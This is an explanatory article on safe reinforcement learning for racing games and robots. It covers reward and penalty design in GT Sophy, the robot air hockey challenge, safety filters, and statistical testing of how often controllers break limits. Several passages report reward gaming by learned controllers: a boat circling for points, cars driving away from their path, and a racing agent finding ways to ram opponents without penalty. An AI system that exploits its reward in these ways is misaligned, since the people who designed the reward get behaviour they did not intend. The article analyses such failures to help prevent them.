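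OpenAI's boat-racing controller never finished the course. Instead, it circled in a lagoon, timing its laps to hit three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players. OpenAI mentions no deduction for crashing, so a collision presumably affected the reward only if it delayed the next target.

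DeepMind (2020) treats the boat's points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, so it changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. A crash penalty alone might have made the boat circle more carefully.

### The reward for Gran Turismo Sophy

Gran Turismo is a realistic PlayStation racing game with the same two limits, the edge of the course and contact with other cars. The research company Sony AI developed a controller for it called GT Sophy. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe its training in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*. The reward combined the terms below, each multiplied by a hand-tuned weight. The table leaves out a small term for tyre slip.

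| Term | Value before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or 0 while off course |
| Passing | Metres gained on nearby cars, negative when the car loses ground |
| Off course | −(time off course) × speed² |
| Wall contact | −(time in contact) × speed² |
| Any collision | −1 |
| Rear-end collision | −(difference in velocity)² |
| Unsporting collision | −1, on one track only |

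The car counts as off course when at least three tyres are out of bounds. The episode continues after the car leaves the course, so the controller can still earn future reward, unlike a crashed drone's. While the car is off course, the controller loses the progress it would have earned, about 5.6 metres per decision at 200 km/h, and receives the penalty.

The squared speed penalises fast shortcuts more than slow ones. A car that cuts across 50 metres of grass at 100 km/h is off course for 1.8 seconds and receives a penalty of 1.8 × 100², or 18,000 points before weighting. At 200 km/h it takes half as long, but the penalty doubles to 36,000. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, the squared term would have produced enormous penalties, so Wurman and colleagues multiplied the time by unsquared speed instead. Both shortcuts then receive 180 points, because speed multiplied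 by time is the distance driven off course. They also doubled this penalty at the first and final chicanes (tight sequences of bends), where cutting corners gained the most.

Large squared penalties also made the network's value estimates unstable during training, so Wurman and colleagues had to cap the size of its updates.

Removing the off-course penalty in solo time trials on another track, Lago Maggiore, reduced the share of laps that stayed within bounds from 98 to 90 per cent and increased the lap time from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds. The penalty therefore reduced violations without slowing the car, but it did not eliminate them. The car earned no reward for progress while off course in either version, which may explain why most laps stayed within bounds even without the penalty.

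### Between aggression and timidity

Collisions were harder to penalise than leaving the course because the controller receives only a signal that two cars touched. Human referees, called stewards, consider who caused a collision and what happened next when deciding whether it deserves a punishment.

Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the designers arrived at the final reward. They started with a penalty for any collision, whoever caused it. With this penalty, the car sometimes braked needlessly near opponents or gave way when they approached, which human rivals could have exploited. To show the effect clearly, the designers trained a version with a very large collision penalty. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove round alone.

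The designers next tried to penalise only the collisions that the car caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a network to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. Under every version of the rules, the controller found ways to hit opponents without a penalty. Just over a week before its first public races, in July 2021, it was still pushing cars out of the way and blocking aggressively in a test against skilled drivers from the game's developer. Those drivers warned that stewards would disqualify it from a real event.

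The final reward combined both ideas, with a small penalty for any collision and larger penalties for contact that was more clearly the controller's fault. The penalty for rear-end collisions grew with the square of the difference in velocity. On Sarthe, where raising the general penalty had made the car drive very timidly, an extra penalty applied to rear-end collisions, sideswipes on a straight, and most collisions in bends.

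The blanket penalty no longer led to overly cautious driving, which Sony AI attributes to improvements in the controller's driving. A more skilful controller can drive close to an opponent with less risk of contact, so the same penalty interferes less with its racing. The right penalty size therefore depended partly on the controller's skill.

The opponents used in training also affected how well the controllers raced and avoided collisions. Sony AI trained five controllers against each of three sets of opponents, then raced them against the finished GT Sophy on the Sarthe track. Controllers trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Those trained against aggressive cars usually crashed when near an opponent in training, so they learned to keep away and raced poorly. Training against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained controllers gave the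 best results for both racing and avoiding collisions.

This experiment is especially relevant to whether reward design is enough, because the collision rate changed when the designers changed the opponents. Training only against copies of itself would not have prepared the controller for human drivers either. Wurman and colleagues give the example of a human who brakes a fraction of a second earlier than the controller would, so a car following closely hits them from behind.

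### What the races showed

In July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo players. The humans won 86 points to 70. Stewards gave the controllers two collision penalties and a warning, and gave the humans one penalty. Wurman and colleagues then enlarged the network, changed the training and adjusted the rewards, and in October GT Sophy won 104 to 52.

The winning controllers still broke the rules. On Sarthe they received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Both sides also received smaller penalties for leaving the course, mainly in the final chicane, one of the two places where the designers had doubled the off-course penalty. This is a good result for a race, where occasional contact is normal under the rules, but it would not be good enough for a limit that must hold at every step.

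The designers got this behaviour through policy selection as well as the reward. Performance kept fluctuating after training had levelled off, so they saved thousands of policies and filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off course. A committee then reviewed the remaining policies, which raced one another and finally human test drivers. On Sarthe, the designers used one policy for the crowded start and a more competitive one after 2,100 metres. The race results therefore reflect the best of many policies, and a typical policy trained on the same reward may have behaved worse.

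### Racing controllers since GT Sophy

Later versions of GT Sophy became a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7, the next game in the series, and Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that they now drive more than 500 cars. Researchers have continued to use penalties of the same kind. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024), which trained a car to drive from camera images, penalised time spent off course or against a wall, multiplied by speed. The wall penalty was meant to stop the car from bouncing off walls to change direction quickly. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, extended camera-based driving to races against other cars. They kept penalties for shortcuts and barriers, and penalised collisions both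 by a fixed amount and by the square of the speed difference.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to correct the original GT Sophy controller without retraining it. In *Residual-MPPI*, they observed that it chose overly aggressive routes because it had learned to stay stable on the simulated grass. They added a planner that adjusts the trained policy's actions during the race to keep the car on the course. According to Sony AI, this took as few as 100 laps of extra data, compared with 80,000 for a method that adapted the policy by further reinforcement learning.

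Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used language models in place of human reward designers. The only instruction was to win races while obeying the usual rules and being a good sport. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions and the system trained controllers on five of them. A second model used video and driving data to pick the best controller, and a person commented on that controller's behaviour before the next round.

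Ma and colleagues compared the final controllers with GT Sophy in races against 19 built-in drivers. A controller was valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy controllers. All ten runs with human comments produced a valid controller, and three of these controllers finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model supplied the comments instead, only three of ten runs produced a valid controller. The paper attributes the failures mostly to collisions and time off course, so a person still had to watch the driving for the rewards to keep it within the rules.

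Validity is a fairly weak test of rule-following here because its threshold is GT Sophy's own record, which includes some contact and some time off course. Ma and colleagues also ranked 100 races by performance and kept only the middle half, which reduces the effect of luck but could discard a race with a rare, very bad crash.

### Cars that obeyed the path by driving away from it

Max Brodeur worked on driving as an intern at the games company Ubisoft, where one reward function was almost 400 lines long. Brodeur's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars* describes a simpler system in which the designer lists unwanted behaviours and sets the maximum share of time each may occupy. Training then adjusts the weights much like Lagrange multipliers, except that they have a fixed total, so the weight on the task reward can rise only when the other weights fall. Setting limits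 instead of choosing penalty weights doesn't prevent a policy from exploiting loopholes.

Cars had to follow a path at a target speed. Brodeur used two constraints, one limiting the share of time a car spent above the target speed and the other limiting the share below it. A single constraint against any deviation would have been impossible to satisfy, because no car can hold one exact speed, and its weight would have kept growing. The two limits must add up to at least 100 per cent, since a car is always either above or below the target. Limits of 50 and 40 per cent, for example, could not both be met.

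A few hours into training, the cars turned round at the start and drove away at the right speed. This satisfied every constraint, because the path constraint measured only a car's distance to the left or right of the path. Brodeur added a constraint that required progress along the path, and after about 20 hours of training the cars drove it properly. Automatic weights had removed the work of balancing the behaviours, but someone still had to watch the cars to notice that a constraint was missing.

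### The Robot Air Hockey Challenge

GT Sophy and the Ubisoft cars offer little basis for comparing penalties with other ways to enforce a limit. A 2023 robotics competition brought several of these methods together. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest, in which teams programmed a seven-joint industrial arm to play air hockey. Teams practised in an idealised simulator, and the organisers then tested their controllers in a modified one that added sensor noise, disturbances to the puck, periods when the cameras lost track of it, and errors in the model of the arm.

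The arm had to keep its mallet over the table and within 2 centimetres of the correct height, and keep each joint within its position and speed limits. The elbow and wrist also had to stay at least 25 centimetres up. Each decision had to take less than 0.02 seconds.

The organisers counted violations in episodes of up to 500 steps, or ten seconds. Breaking a mallet limit at any time in an episode added 3 penalty points, breaking a joint position limit added 2, and breaking a joint speed limit added 1. Slow computation added between 0.5 and 2. The organisers used these points to score the test, while each team chose what to reward or penalise in training.

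In the qualifying stage, each team played 1,000 episodes of three tasks: defending against a shot, hitting the puck into the goal, and moving it to a good position for a shot. A controller was classed as deployable if it received up to 500 points on a task, improvable if it received up to 1,500, and non-deployable above that. Full games lasted 15 minutes, equivalent to 90 episodes, and the thresholds were 45 and 135 points.

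A controller could therefore average about half a point per episode and still be rated "deployable". It could move its mallet out of bounds in 166 of 1,000 episodes and qualify, if it broke no other limit. Points also did not depend on severity, so one step slightly over a limit added as many points as ten seconds far beyond it.

### How the leading teams kept within the limits

AiRLIHockey won the qualifying stage with a mostly classical controller. Its designers computed optimal shots in advance and trained a network to imitate them, because solving the full problem during play would have taken too long. A planner then chose the mallet's movement within the arm's limits, and hand-written rules determined when to shoot, defend or prepare.

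Air-HocKIT came second with reinforcement learning, training five policies with PPO and using hand-written rules to switch between them. Liu and colleagues say the team designed its rewards to produce safe as well as accurate movements, but the formulas they outline contain no explicit term for breaking a joint or mallet limit. The team also used recorded movements to correct its simulator, in which the arm's position had differed from its position in the test by up to 1 centimetre, half of the permitted height error.

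RL3_polimi included an explicit penalty for violations in all its rewards. It trained neural networks to defend and counter-attack, using ATACOM, a method that converts their outputs into movements that respect the limits. For hitting and preparing, it wrote rules by hand and used learning only to tune their parameters.

SpaceR trained a single policy with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of the game and trains the policy inside that model. The table includes the organisers' own ATACOM controller for comparison. The score weights success at hitting and defending twice as heavily as success at preparing.

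| Controller | Score | Penalty points: defend | Penalty points: hit | Penalty points: prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | 73.8 | 88.5 | 327.5 | 132 |
| Air-HocKIT | 66.2 | 165 | 113 | 341 |
| RL3_polimi | 41.0 | 1.5 | 920 | 329 |
| SpaceR | 34.4 | 95 | 35 | 221 |
| Organisers' ATACOM | 27.8 | 33 | 23.5 | 0 |

RL3_polimi had the third-highest score but ranked below every deployable team because it received 920 penalty points in the hitting task. GXU-LIPE placed third, with a score of 37.1 and up to 475.5 penalty points on a task. The only entry with no penalty points never scored in the hitting task and stopped fewer than one shot in five.

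### SpaceR's reward without penalties for the limits

*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024) is SpaceR's own account of its controller's reward. The controller gained ⅔ of a point for scoring a goal, lost 1 for conceding one, and lost ⅓ for a fault, which meant leaving the puck on its own side for more than 15 seconds. The fault penalty matched the rules of the game, in which three faults took a point off the score. The reward had no term for joint limits or the height of the mallet.

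Code outside the policy handled those limits, so the policy didn't have to learn them from penalties. The policy chose only a target point on the table, within the area the arm could reach. A standard geometric calculation turned this point into joint movements, with extra weight on keeping the mallet at the right height. The code then cut off any movement that exceeded a joint's speed limit. The calculation was not exact enough to prevent every violation.

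The penalties that Orsula did use affected how boldly the robot played. When the reward for scoring equalled the penalty for conceding, the robot kept its mallet near the centre of the table and tried aggressively to intercept the puck, which often let in goals. If every attack ended in a goal for one side or the other, attacking would break even at a 50 per cent chance of scoring with equal weights, and at 60 per cent with a reward two-thirds the size of the penalty. SpaceR normally used the more cautious two-thirds setting, but switched to equal weights when it was behind and to a policy with no reward for scoring when it was well ahead.

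Orsula also tested a policy against an unfamiliar opponent. The policy, trained only against the organisers' controller, beat that controller by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1 but lost by 14.3 to 0.7 to a policy that had trained against many versions of itself. These results concern goals, not safety limits, but they show that a policy that performs excellently under its training conditions can do very badly outside them.

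### Did engineered parts comply better?

Liu and colleagues conclude that penalty-based training is brittle because it can satisfy the limits in situations like those in training but may fail catastrophically in unfamiliar ones. They also say that teams with more engineered components complied better. A plausible explanation for the brittleness is that, if the penalty starts only when the mallet is 2 centimetres from the correct height, a policy can learn to keep it 1.5 centimetres away. A modelling error of 1 centimetre then puts the mallet over the limit.

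The full-game results fit this conclusion less well. The table gives the range of penalty points per game in each of the tournament's two rounds.

| Team | Tournament points | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | 33 | 54–68 | 66–78 |
| SpaceR | 21 | 25–151 | 7–94 |
| Air-HocKIT | 20 | 93.5–358 | 3–17 |
| RL3_polimi | 11 | 196–321 | 44–95 |

AiRLIHockey, the most heavily engineered of the four, won all eleven of its games but exceeded the 45-point threshold for a deployable controller in every one. Air-HocKIT, which used learned skills, stayed far below the threshold in all six of its second-round games. Its high counts in the first round came from a fault in the part that combined the skills. The fault also made it lose games it had dominated, including one in which it outscored its opponent 57 to 2. After the team repaired the fault, the same general approach had the fewest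 violations of the four.

RL3_polimi's results come closest to a comparison within one team. All its rewards included a penalty for violations, yet it received 1.5 points for defending and 920 for hitting. The hitting controller, the one with hand-written rules, also used a solver to convert its movements into feasible joint positions. The team found that tiny changes to this controller's parameters could greatly increase violations. The use of ATACOM for defending may explain why that task went so much better, but the two tasks also required different movements.

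No experiment in the competition changed only the way a controller handled its limits. Teams also differed in their algorithms, their robotics experience and how carefully they matched their simulators to the test. Liu and colleagues added the simulator's disturbances one at a time, but they measured task success, not violations. Losing sight of the puck and disturbing its motion reduced success the most. They acknowledge that their sample is small. They describe the methods of only four teams, which leaves out the two with the most penalty points per game in the tournament.

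A fairer test would train the same policy with a penalty, with a component that restricts its actions, and with both, then count violations in the familiar and modified simulators. Without this test, the competition is better evidence that policies can violate limits in unfamiliar conditions than that penalties cause those violations.

On the real robots, the organisers added their own safeguards rather than relying on each team's controller to respect the limits. The controllers had not been trained with the physical system's delay of about 40 milliseconds, so movements that were reasonable in simulation could be dangerous. The organisers checked each action before the arm carried it out and adjusted it to keep the mallet at table height. They also fitted a mallet that gives way under pressure. With these protections and some tuning, the top three teams' controllers played two complete games,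 though all performed considerably worse than in simulation. Orsula had to smooth SpaceR's commands before its robot could play safely, which slowed its reactions. Orsula suggests adding further objectives or constraints to the policy.

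## Measuring violations and testing a trained controller

Penalty points like those in the air hockey competition combine several kinds of failure into one number. An engineer deciding whether to use a controller needs at least five separate figures: the share of steps on which it breaks a limit, the share of episodes in which it does so, how far it goes past the limit, its return, and how many violations occurred during training.

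### Steps, episodes and depth

The share of steps with a violation measures how much of the time a machine spends outside its limits. It suits damage that builds up, such as a motor overheating above its torque limit. The share of episodes with a violation measures how often an attempt goes wrong, which matters more when a single violation is a crash.

The share of steps that break a limit can be much lower than the share of episodes that contain a violation. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart using plain soft actor-critic (SAC), with no penalty for violations. The cart or the pole left its permitted range on only 1.5 per cent of steps, but in 32.4 per cent of episodes. If all episodes are equally long, the unsafe ones spent on average less than 5 per cent of their steps over a limit.

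Neither share measures how large a violation is. Yun and colleagues' drone exceeded its ceiling by a few millimetres, which would be harmless if the ceiling were only an altitude limit but would mean a collision if it were concrete.

The return matters because a controller can avoid violations by doing nothing useful or by ending the episode early. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an episode as failed if the controller exceeds its safety budget or doesn't complete its task. One of the paper's controllers, trained with a Lagrange multiplier, drove a simulated car to a series of goals. It exceeded the budget in 3.7 per cent of episodes and didn't complete the task in 10.1 per cent. It failed in 13.7 per cent overall, so counting only violations would have missed most of the failures.

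### A comparison on six tasks

Kushwaha and Biron's main experiment used a cart and pole, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, and one that moves in three dimensions. Each machine had to hold a position in one task and follow a path in another, with limits on every part of its state. They trained five controllers per method with different random seeds and tested each for 50 episodes.

Besides plain SAC, they trained SAC with a fixed penalty for violations, SAC with a multiplier that allowed violations on 1 per cent of steps, and SAC with a safety filter. The filter uses a learned model to predict the effect of each action. If the predicted state comes too close to a limit, the filter replaces the action with the nearest one that satisfies a step-by-step version of the earlier barrier rule:

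h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state) + margin

As before, h is the distance to the limit. The margin allows for errors in the model. On these tasks η was 0.5, so in one step a cart 40 centimetres from its limit could come no closer to it than 20 centimetres plus the margin.

The table gives the share of unsafe episodes, followed by the average return. An episode counts as unsafe if it breaks any limit built into the filter.

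| Task | Plain SAC | Fixed penalty | Multiplier | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, holding | 32.4%, 137 | 6.0%, 118 | 3.6%, 136 | 0%, 136 |
| Cart and pole, path | 58.0%, 141 | 1.2%, 136 | 9.6%, 137 | 0%, 136 |
| 2D drone, holding | 0%, 218 | 0%, 215 | 0%, 218 | 0%, 218 |
| 2D drone, path | 39.2%, 220 | 0%, 209 | 0.8%, 217 | 0%, 214 |
| 3D drone, holding | 2.8%, 222 | 0%, 214 | 0%, 218 | 0%, 223 |
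| 3D drone, path | 2.0%, 212 | 0%, 192 | 0%, 204 | 0%, 213 |

The fixed penalty eliminated violations on the drones but not on the cart. Its return on the first task averaged 118 but varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 41. Four controllers with returns near 136 and one near 45 would give that average and spread. The same reward and algorithm can evidently produce both good and bad controllers.

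The filter had no unsafe episodes, but it enforces only the limits that the designer builds into it. For the 3D drone, these were the altitude and, when holding position, the yaw. The drone broke other limits, such as those on speed and tilt, on 6.3 per cent of steps when holding position and 12.6 per cent when following the path, about as often as under plain SAC. The fixed penalty and the multiplier covered every limit and reduced these violations to zero.

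Kushwaha and Biron then combined the filter with a multiplier that covered all the limits. This eliminated the remaining violations, but the returns fell to 219 and 204, almost the same as with the multiplier alone. The filter's higher return on the 3D drone had therefore depended on violating limits that the other methods satisfied.

The filter did reduce violations during training. On the 2D path task, it had 5.7 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.8 for the fixed penalty and 24.5 for the multiplier. For a controller that trains on real hardware, this reduction could matter more than the small differences between the finished controllers.

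A linear-quadratic regulator with the benchmark's default weights served as a baseline. When holding position, it kept the pole up with a return of 136 and was unsafe in 8 per cent of episodes, much less often than plain SAC. On the path task, it broke a limit in every episode, because the path took the cart too far from the state for which the regulator's linear model is accurate. The comparison favours the learned controllers, because their settings were tuned and the regulator's were not.

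### Where looking one step ahead is not enough

On two other tasks, the filter did worse than a penalty. The first was a simulated two-legged walker with a speed limit. The filter's model predicted the contact between feet and ground poorly, and the walker exceeded the limit on 2.4 per cent of steps. With the fixed penalty, the walker never exceeded the limit and its return was slightly higher.

The second was a small robot in a narrow corridor. It can push only in the direction it faces, so it has to turn before it can move away from a wall. A filter that looks only one step ahead can't plan that turn. The robot hit its limits in 26.4 per cent of episodes with the filter and 16.4 per cent with the multiplier. The fixed penalty cut the rate to 6 per cent, but the return fell from more than 800 to 116.

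On a similar task, where the robot circled inside a square, no episodes were unsafe with the filter, compared with 3.2 per cent with the fixed penalty and 11.2 per cent with the multiplier.

### The same penalty on different machines

Kushwaha and Biron repeated the fixed-penalty training with one tenth and ten times the original penalty weight. The table again gives the share of unsafe episodes and the return.

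| Task | Weight × 0.1 | Original weight | Weight × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, holding | 26%, 138 | 6%, 118 | 0%, 135 |
| Cart and pole, path | 56%, 139 | 1%, 136 | 0%, 135 |
| 2D drone, holding | 0%, 218 | 0%, 215 | 0%, 121 |
| 2D drone, path | 0%, 217 | 0%, 209 | 1%, 116 |
| 3D drone, holding | 0%, 219 | 0%, 214 | 3%, 107 |
| 3D drone, path | 0%, 205 | 0%, 192 | 0%, 75 |

None of the three settings worked well on every task. The heaviest penalty made the cart safe with almost no loss of return, but it roughly halved the drones' returns and made two of the drone tasks slightly less safe.

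On each machine, however, one of the three weights eliminated unsafe episodes and kept the return close to that of plain SAC. A fixed penalty can therefore match the filter on these limits if the designer tunes it for each machine. The sweep doesn't show whether the lightest penalty also kept the drones within the limits the filter left out.

The filter avoids this search for a weight, but it also needs tuning. For each task, Kushwaha and Biron had to choose which limits to build in and how large a margin to use.

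### A drone that is 5 per cent too heavy

All of these tests used the simulated machine from training. Kushwaha and Biron then changed the machine slightly and ran 20 more episodes per controller for each change. These are the shares of unsafe episodes for the 3D drone. The downward force equals 3 per cent of the drone's weight.

| Task and change | Plain SAC | Fixed penalty | Multiplier | Filter |
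|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding, 5% heavier | 100% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Holding, 5% lighter | 61% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Holding, downward force | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Path, 5% heavier | 100% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Path, 5% lighter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Path, downward force | 69% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

Adding 5 per cent to the drone's mass made most episodes unsafe under every method. The simulated motors can vary their thrust by only 10 per cent around the level needed to hover, so the extra mass uses up half of the drone's reserve for climbing. Kushwaha and Biron replaced the filter's learned model with the simulator's own equations for the standard drone, but the heavier drone still sank below its altitude limit every time.

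The fixed penalty performed best with the extra mass, possibly because it had produced the most cautious controllers, which also had the lowest returns. But it did worse than the multiplier and the filter under the downward force, so it wasn't the most robust method overall.

Kushwaha and Biron reduced the failures by choosing the filter's margin using episodes that included these changes. The heavier drone was then unsafe in at most 16 per cent of episodes. The new margin on the 3D drone was two to eight times the original.

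The most damaging change for the cart was a one-step delay between decision and action, which made at least 77 per cent of episodes unsafe for every SAC-based method.

GS and colleagues found that sensor noise can cancel the benefit of training with a constraint. With perfect sensors, the car trained with a multiplier exceeded its safety budget in 3.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 19.5 per cent for the car trained with ordinary PPO. When they added random noise scaled to 5 per cent of each sensor reading's range, the rates were 18.5 per cent with the multiplier and 14.6 per cent without it, and both cars failed to complete the task most of the time. Noise of the same relative size in the motor commands made almost no difference. They trained only one controller per method, so another training run might give different figures.

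### How many clean episodes are enough

A controller can finish a test without a violation by chance. The exact binomial test gives the probability of this for an assumed violation rate. If a controller violates a constraint in 5 per cent of episodes, the probability that it completes n independent episodes without a violation is 0.95ⁿ, which is 7.7 per cent for 50 episodes and first falls below 5 per cent at 59. An engineer who runs 59 episodes and sees no violations can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk of a violation in an episode is below 5 per cent.

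The test can also allow some failures. If the true risk is 5 per cent, the chance of at most one failure in 100 episodes is 3.7 per cent and the chance of at most two is 11.8 per cent, so the test allows one failure but not two. Kushwaha and Biron calculate that the same standard allows 4 failures in 200 episodes or 8 in 300.

Longer tests are less likely to reject a good controller. A controller with a true risk of 1 per cent passes the 59-episode test 55 per cent of the time and the 300-episode test more than 99 per cent of the time.

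If there are no failures in n episodes, the highest risk consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9 per cent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 per cent after 50. The legged robot described earlier, which completed 40 trials without a fall, could still fall in up to 7.2 per cent of trials. An engineer needs about 30,000 clean episodes to show that a risk is below 1 in 10,000. Running that many is practical in a fast simulator but rarely on a real robot.

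The zeros in Kushwaha and Biron's first table come from 50 episodes per controller, so any of those controllers could have a risk of up to 5.8 per cent. They therefore ran a separate test of 300 episodes on the controllers for the six main tasks and two running robots. Without a filter, 12 of 40 controllers trained with plain SAC passed, compared with 35 of 40 with the fixed penalty and 31 of 40 with the multiplier. Penalties in training clearly helped, but without the test an engineer would have accepted several controllers that fail it.

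With a filter added after training, 114 of the 120 passed. To choose the filter's margin, Kushwaha and Biron tested a fixed list of margins, usually from largest to smallest, on 300 new episodes each. They stopped at the first failure and kept the last margin that had passed. An unsafe margin can be kept only if the first unsafe one on the list passes by luck, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time.

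Passing could mean a much lower return. For the running robots trained with plain SAC, the filter reduced the average return from 7,267 to 543 because it had to slow them down.

### What a passed test covers

The test result applies to one finished controller under the starting states and conditions used in the test. It no longer applies if the controller trains further or the drone's mass increases by 5 per cent.

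Mixing several conditions in one test helps, but the average can hide a dangerous condition. Kushwaha and Biron also ran tests that drew one of six conditions at random for each episode. A drone that never failed in five of these conditions could fail in almost 30 per cent of episodes in the sixth and still have an overall risk below 5 per cent.

The episodes must also be independent. In a simulator, GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new noise for every episode. *Physical AI* warns that trials on a real robot may share a setup, an operator or a continuous period of operation. Fifty trials on one afternoon with one battery may therefore provide less evidence than the formula implies.

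Testing many controllers and choosing the best makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Suppose an engineer gives the 59-episode test to 20 controllers that each have a 5 per cent risk. The chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. GT Sophy was chosen from thousands of saved policies, and a policy chosen this way needs a new test on episodes that were not used to choose it.

A passed test is also weak evidence that the reward design reliably produces safe controllers. If five training runs all produce safe controllers, the same formula gives an upper bound of 45 per cent on the share of future runs that would produce unsafe ones. Showing reliability takes many training runs as well as many test episodes.

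Percentages alone don't show how small a test was. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares two policies for a robot that handles pancakes, one successful in 15 of 18 attempts (83 per cent) and the other in 11 of 17 (65 per cent). If all success rates are assumed to be equally likely before the test, the chance that the first policy is better is roughly 90 per cent. With the same percentages from ten times as many attempts, there would be almost no doubt that it is better.

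### Faults in the test itself

A statistical test can't correct a badly designed experiment. Kushwaha and Biron found two faults in the drone tasks they used in earlier versions of their paper. The benchmark software ignored their chosen starting states without warning and used its own, so about a third of the 2D drone's episodes and two thirds of the 3D drone's began with the drone tilted past its limit. The 3D drone's path also required it to exceed its speed limit on 41 per cent of steps.

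No controller could have avoided these violations, so the counts mixed errors by the controller with errors in the test. For the new version, they started every episode well inside the limits, shrank the path to 70 per cent of its original size, corrected the learning algorithm and repeated every experiment.

They withdrew several earlier claims, including a 96.8 per cent reduction in violations on drone path-following and zero violations on the cart and pole. The corrected evaluation found that a PPO controller trained with the earlier method broke a limit on about 14 per cent of steps, even with the filter.

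Comparisons between methods can be unfair in other ways. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning using the original code. Some studies had tuned only the safe method, or had given it an easier range of starting states. Others had made the ordinary learner continue after a crash, so it also had to learn to recover from situations that would be unrecoverable in reality. When Hamilton and colleagues removed these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

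A test can also be too short to reveal a fault. The drifting cart passed a 500-step test but later ran off its track.

### Training with a filter and then removing it

A controller trained with a safety filter is never exposed to the full consequences of its unsafe actions, so it may come to rely on the filter. This is a problem if engineers want to remove the filter after training. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give two reasons to remove it on humanoid robots: onboard computing power is limited, and noisy estimates of the robot's state make a filter unreliable.

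Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers to study this dependence. In one experiment, a spacecraft had to dock with another while obeying a speed limit that became stricter as it approached. The table shows how controllers trained with PPO performed without the filter, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training | Successful dockings | Violating steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 47% | 132 |
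| Penalty for violations | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter only | 83% | 155 |
| Filter and penalty for corrections | 89% | 1.2 |

Controllers trained with the filter but without penalties depended on it to stay within a speed limit. When run without it, they docked successfully almost as often as with it, but they exceeded the limit for most of each flight. Adding penalties during training, either for violations or for corrections by the filter, reduced these violations.

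With another type of filter, the success rate also showed this dependence. Controllers trained without a correction penalty docked in 92 per cent of attempts with the filter and 34 per cent without it. For controllers trained with the penalty, removing the filter still lowered the rate from 73 to 46 per cent in two dimensions, but in three dimensions the rate stayed at about 90 per cent. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers sometimes become dependent on the filter, and that a correction penalty makes this less likely.

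Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The safety reward penalised actions that broke the filter's rule, and the penalty grew with the action's distance from the nearest safe one. When the controller was tested without the filter, the safety reward accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The ordinary reward was a weak comparison, because it deducted only 1 point for a collision but gave 20 for one step at full speed towards the goal.

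Yang and colleagues then trained a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, with both the filter and the safety reward. After training, it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 30 centimetres high without the filter, while a policy trained without either stumbled on the same stairs.

### Why a correction penalty helps

A filter can also remove the signal that a controller learns from. Suppose the filter allows a push of at most 3 newtons towards the end of the track. If the policy outputs 5, 8 or 10 newtons, the cart receives 3 each time and the reward is the same, so the reward doesn't show that 5 newtons is closer to a safe choice than 10. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this *action aliasing*.

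In Kushwaha and Biron's study, this stopped 4 of 10 training runs on the cart and pole from learning at all. In one of them, the filter mapped 55 per cent of the possible actions to a single action. They solved the problem by subtracting

0.3 × [(proposed action − executed action) / largest action]²

from the reward. With a maximum push of 10 newtons, a proposal of 5 newtons in the example loses 0.012 points and a proposal of 10 loses 0.147, so the learner again has a reason to move towards 3. All four runs then recovered. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.3, one run recovered only partially.

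The correction penalty did not always teach the controller to respect the limits without the filter. When Kushwaha and Biron switched the filter off, the drones trained with it averaged at most 2.1 per cent unsafe episodes in every task. But the cart that had to hold its position was unsafe in 29.5 per cent of episodes, almost as often as under plain SAC.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) found that controllers trained with a safety filter depended on it in a harder drone task, where the path ran slightly outside the permitted region. The filter planned 20 steps ahead. During training, the drone broke a limit on 0.22 per cent of steps with the filter, compared with 67 per cent for the best version that used only a violation penalty. In testing, none of the finished controllers broke a limit with the filter on, but all of them did with it off.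 Larger penalties reduced the number of violations without the filter.

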